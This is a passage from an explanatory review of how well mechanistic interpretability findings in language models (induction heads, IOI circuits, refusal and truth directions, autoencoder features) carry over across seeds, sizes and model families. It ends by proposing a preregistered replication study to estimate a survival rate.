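Zhao and colleagues think that many of the remaining jumps come from testing only one run at each size. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Testing a single run at each size could show a similar jump.

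A steady change across sizes can easily look like a sudden jump. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds rises steadily across four increasing sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. If a researcher trains one model at each size, there is a 54% chance that the results will show a clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger size.

The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so scoring by whole answers can't explain them. There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than single runs would suggest. One-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were. Some three-layer models did, though models had to be larger before most runs succeeded. A mechanism may therefore be able to form in models much smaller than those in which researchers first find it.

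They also tested real language models, but fully independent training runs would have taken too much compute. Instead, they gave Qwen2.5 models a random new final attention layer and output matrix, then trained them further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 80 seeds per mixture. When questions made up 10% of the text, some of the 0.5B models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5B models consistently scored around or above 25%. The 0.5B models also split into two groups by loss. This is good evidence that models trained with different seeds can divide sharply, but much of the difference here was in answer format, and all models of the same size started from the same pre-trained weights.

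#### When an average describes no model

The grammar experiment is probably the most relevant to mechanisms. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. With one mixture of training data, most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer models were more consistent, but they didn't all learn the same rule. Most scored 100%, while some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule.

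An average over seeds would be misleading in a case like this. If half the runs have a circuit that explains 90% of an effect and the other half have one that explains 10%, the average of 50% describes none of them. The slope in the worked example still describes the average, but its projection to 70B is no longer a likely result for a single model. It would be better to report separate trends for the share of runs that have the mechanism and its strength in those runs. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

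Estimating these shares takes many seeds. If five of ten runs have a mechanism, the 95% interval for the true share is about 24% to 76%. Ten runs per size, the most that Pythia offers, are enough to notice two groups but not to track a gradual change in their proportions. Trott sees a possible example of two groups in the two layers where previous-token heads form in Pythia-14M, but nine seeds are too few to estimate the shares well.

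*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and that some of the remaining jumps appear as a split between two groups of seeds. Both sides are partly right, since some jumps come from the scoring and others from real differences between runs, whose probability changes gradually with model size. This is somewhat encouraging for extrapolation, because a gradual change in probability may be visible in small models before most of them have the mechanism.

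### If tools can examine every new model

Trott thinks a theory of generalizability would be useful even if automated tools could analyze each new model from scratch. It would give the field a shared vocabulary. It would also predict which models should share a mechanism, and in what respects, which would indicate how well the field understands them.

There are also practical reasons to keep extrapolating. A tool can't examine a model that hasn't been trained, and the memorization study concerns a developer who must decide whether to pay for a training run. Automated analysis also takes substantial compute. The circuit searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues took about 736 GPU-hours, although the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues estimate that running all the training data through a model once takes about a third as much compute as training the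 model, so they tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence.

A trend from smaller models also helps to reveal errors in automated tools. Suppose extrapolating from nine runs at each smaller size gives a prediction that a circuit will explain 57% of an effect in a 70B model, give or take 12 points, but a tool reports 15%. Without the prediction, there would be no reason to question the tool's result. With it, researchers can see that either the trend doesn't hold at 70B or the tool has missed most of the circuit, and ablating the circuit expected from the smaller models could show which.

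## How often do findings survive?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often interpretability findings hold in other models. Such a base rate would be useful when a finding comes from only one model, with no trend across sizes to extrapolate.

The closest thing to a systematic count of how many findings survive is a pilot study by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers, with a language model doing most of the annotation under human supervision. They also searched citations, code repositories and forum posts for signs that each claim had replicated, but their analysis script has the replication tables disabled. Their main result is that the wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest more about causes than the method supports, such as calling something "the circuit" after showing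 only that it is one circuit that affects the behavior. They warn against reading this figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

Other projects have different aims. *Mechanist* (2026) uses 16 recent interpretability papers as reproduction targets to compare AI research systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes some circuits as universal but many as specific to a model or task. That is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often findings survive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists work on a broader range of models and model families as an open problem.

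### Four levels of survival

The number of findings that survive depends on how much of a finding must hold in the second model. We can distinguish four levels of survival, each defined slightly differently for claims about computation and claims about representation.

| Level | For a claim about how a model does a task | For a claim about what a model represents |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The second model does the task or makes the same kind of error | The information or overall pattern is there |
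| Component | It has a part that passes the same test | A neuron, feature or direction tracks the same property |
| Algorithm | Interventions show that its parts carry out the same steps | Changing the neuron, feature or direction has similar effects |
| Complete explanation | These steps explain nearly all of the behavior, on varied inputs | The neuron, feature or direction explains nearly all of the model's use of the property |

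A finding usually has to pass each level before it can pass the next, but there are exceptions. For example, Pythia-160M has a head with the induction pattern even though the model did worse than uniform guessing on one test of induction.

Few explanations are complete even in the model they came from. GPT-2 small usually ranks the right name above the wrong one in IOI sentences even when both names occur twice, and the simple algorithm proposed to explain its behavior can't account for this. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that break the algorithm's assumptions and concluded that circuits may be more flexible than researchers had recognized.

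### A finding that passes the first level and fails the last

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025) repeated a 2024 study of what determines whether a model repeats a fact from training or a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with "Apple" or "Google". The original study attributed the outcome in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B to a few specialized attention heads. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed this in both models, then tested Llama 3.1 8B.

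The behavior recurred in Llama, which gave the true answer only 15% of the time, but the specialized heads mostly did not recur. One head clearly favored the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads.

Interventions also had different effects in the two models. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, apparently because these heads suppress copying. In Llama, strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer raised the share only from 15% to 22%, and disabling the head that favored the false answer had the same effect.

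The explanation was incomplete even in GPT-2 small. The intervention made true answers more common than false ones only for prompts about cars, computers and internet companies. Prompts about cars and computers made up more than half of the original data, and many of their product names begin with the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator".

The Llama result may instead come from how the researchers chose heads. They converted each head's output directly into token scores, and they note that this method may be unreliable in larger models. They therefore can't tell whether Llama lacks specialized heads or the method missed them.

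### The same direction, with three different scores

The test can matter as much as the models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved refusal directions between 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They translated each direction with a linear map between the two models' residual streams, added it while the second model answered harmless prompts, and calculated

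recovery = (refusals with the translated direction − refusals with none) / (refusals with the model's own direction − refusals with none).

If the model's own direction raises refusals from 0% to 80% and the translated one raises them to 40%, recovery is 50%.

Recovery averaged 54% when the researchers fitted the map on ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%. Recovery was 2% when they fitted the map only on math word problems. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the high scores aren't a side effect of disturbing the model.

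The 102% is good evidence that refusal works similarly in these models, because we can't expect a map to translate a direction accurately if its training prompts never involved refusal. But a researcher who had tried only the math problems could have reported that the direction doesn't transfer at all.

The average also leaves out Mistral-7B as a target because its own direction didn't work well enough. Mistral refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of transfer, but a base rate would have to count it as a model that largely lacked the behavior.

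Armstrong and colleagues also tested a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Each model's own version of this direction helped it choose answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On ARC, a set of science questions, it clearly helped all but the two smallest of the 11 models.

### The findings so far

The table lists 14 findings that researchers have tested in separately trained models. It leaves out findings they followed only through checkpoints or fine-tuning of one model. Each finding's level is the highest that the evidence supports for most of the models or units tested.

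| Claim | Models tested | Level passed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple heads** | | | |
| Previous-token heads form early in training | Pythia, 14M to 410M | Component | Their layer varied with seed and size |
| Induction heads exist | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, OLMo and OLMoE, 70M to 7B | Component | They mattered less for learning from examples in larger models |
| Successor heads exist | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, 31M to 12B | Component | GPT-2 Large has none |
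| Some heads attend to the word that settles a noun's meaning | Pythia, 14M and 410M | Component | They were more general in the 410M model, but removing them did about 30 times less damage |
| **Task circuits** | | | |
| IOI uses the same main steps at different sizes | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | Algorithm | The 160M circuit has no duplicate-token heads |
| IOI uses the same kinds of head in different families | Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, about 1B active parameters | Component | The heads whose removal did most damage differed |
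| A few heads decide between a known fact and a false statement | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1, 124M to 8B | Behavior | Altering the strongest heads had little effect in Llama |
| **Neurons** | | | |
| An individual neuron has a counterpart in another seed | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M | Behavior | Only about 1% to 6% of neurons had one |
| A single neuron tracks French text | Pythia, 70M and 6.9B | Component | Zeroing it did about 40 times less damage in the larger model |
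| **Directions** | | | |
| One direction controls refusal | Several chat families, 1B to 72B | Algorithm | Some Llama 2 models still refused when given their system prompt |
| One direction separates true from false statements | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Component | It covered more topics in larger models |
| One direction separates right from wrong answers | Five chat families, 1B to 72B | Component | It didn't clearly help the two smallest models on science questions |
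| **Autoencoder features** | | | |
| Features match across seeds | Pythia-70M, nine seeds | Behavior | Even after rotation, many matched features responded to different text |
| Features miss Serbian text more often than reworded English | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | Behavior | The ratio fell from about nine to three |

Counting by kind of claim gives the following totals.

| Kind of claim | Behavior only | Component | Algorithm | Complete explanation |
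|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple heads | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Task circuits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Directions | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autoencoder features | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 14 findings reached at least the component level, but only two reached the algorithm level. Simple heads and directions did better than individual neurons and autoencoder features, although there are too few of each to rank them with confidence.

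A low entry doesn't always mean a finding failed at the next level, because researchers often didn't test it there. For example, Gould and colleagues closely examined only one successor head, in one model, to see how predictions depend on it. Successor heads might well reach the algorithm level if someone repeated that work in other model families. The entries also involve judgment, and a stricter reader could reasonably move several of them down.

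### Why the count is not a rate

The findings in the table are not a random sample, because researchers often choose mechanisms that seem likely to recur, such as induction heads, or tasks that small models can already do, such as IOI. Ten of the 14 rows include Pythia, so a peculiarity of that suite could affect most of the table.

Failed tests are probably missing from the published record too. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. Suppose half of findings survive a test in a new model, and researchers publish every success but only a third of the failures. Out of 100 tests, readers would see 50 successes and about 17 failures, so the survival rate would appear to be about 75%.

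The table also contains little evidence about large models. Only five rows include a model above 10 billion parameters. Three of those rows concern directions, and none concerns a task circuit. According to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), most circuit discovery has used models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Even a random sample of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 8 of 10 randomly chosen findings survived, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 44% to 97%. For 10 of 14, it would run from about 42% to 92%.

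Replication rates from other fields can't replace a measured survival rate for interpretability findings. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) cites a project in which 36% of 100 psychology replications gave a significant result, and a newer one in which replications of 151 of 274 claims (55%) from the social and behavioral sciences did. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) describes another project, Many Labs, that reported a replication rate of 85%. These rates differ so much that the choice of studies and the definition of success must matter a lot. The projects also repeated experiments on new samples of people, which is a different test from looking for one model's circuit in another.

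*The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) argues that a pooled rate such as the 36% has no stable meaning, because it combines different fields, effect sizes and conditions. A single rate for interpretability would have the same problem, since it could rise just because researchers tested more attention heads and fewer neurons. Separate rates for each kind of claim and each level would be more useful, though they would need more data.

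### A study that would give a rate

To estimate the rate, researchers would start with a list of published claims about mechanisms in language models, such as the 186 claims from Joshi and colleagues. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also lists known circuits and the models researchers found them in, although it says the list is incomplete. Researchers would then draw papers at random and pick one claim from each, because claims from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together.

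If 80 of 100 claims survived, the 95% interval for the survival rate would be about 71% to 87%. If the sample contained 20 claims of each of the five kinds and 16 of one kind survived, the interval for that kind would be about 56% to 94%. A hundred claims would therefore give a useful overall rate but only a rough comparison between kinds, such as circuits and directions.

#### Fixing the tests in advance

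Before running any tests, the researchers would write down the prompts, interventions and cutoffs that define a pass at each level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that psychology responded to its replication crisis partly with preregistration, in which researchers record their plans in advance, and with registered reports, which journals review before the results are known. Registered reports would also help get failures published.

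Whether a finding survives can depend on small methodological choices. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, note that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a test in which a repeated analysis found an overlapping circuit, but the correlation between the circuit's output scores and the full model's was 0.72 instead of 0.66. Whether this counts as a replication depends on the tolerance, which is easy to adjust after seeing the result.

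The same problem appears in tests of introspection in much larger models. Anthropic reported that its Claude models could sometimes notice when researchers inserted a concept into their activations. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, describes a failed attempt to reproduce this in an open model. Its author suspects that Anthropic's later training explains the difference. But the post also cites a study that found some signs of introspection in open models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. That study used a more lenient measure, shifts in token scores instead of the model's actual answers.

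#### Choosing the models and controls

The researchers would first rerun each claim on its original model, because a finding that fails there has a different problem from one that fails elsewhere. Dotsinski and colleagues found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met the original study's criterion. The main findings held after they corrected this, but another study's findings might not.

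The researchers would then test the claim on at least two suites it didn't come from, at several sizes and with several seeds where these exist. A claim from GPT-2 could be tested on Pythia and OLMo, and a claim from Pythia on OLMo and Gemma. OLMo 2 goes up to 32B, which would extend the tests well beyond the usual range of sizes. Researchers would count models that can't do the task as failures of behavior and exclude them when calculating how often the component or algorithm survives.

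Each test also needs a control that should fail. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can give plausible interpretations even of a network with random weights. Researchers can easily check for this using Pythia's checkpoint from before training. If a test finds the claimed component there too, finding it in a trained model is no evidence that the model learned it.

The amount of computing looks manageable. Dotsinski and colleagues used about 98 GPU-hours, including failed runs, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. A hundred studies of that size would take roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, about a seventh of what Pythia-12B took to train, although the hardware differs. The labor may be harder to fund. Dotsinski and colleagues had to combine code from several branches, fix errors and rewrite some of the code in another programming language. Shared tools should reduce this work,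 and CircuitKIT already runs the same circuit analysis on six model families. However, seven of its 13 discovery methods have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2, so the tools also need testing on other models.
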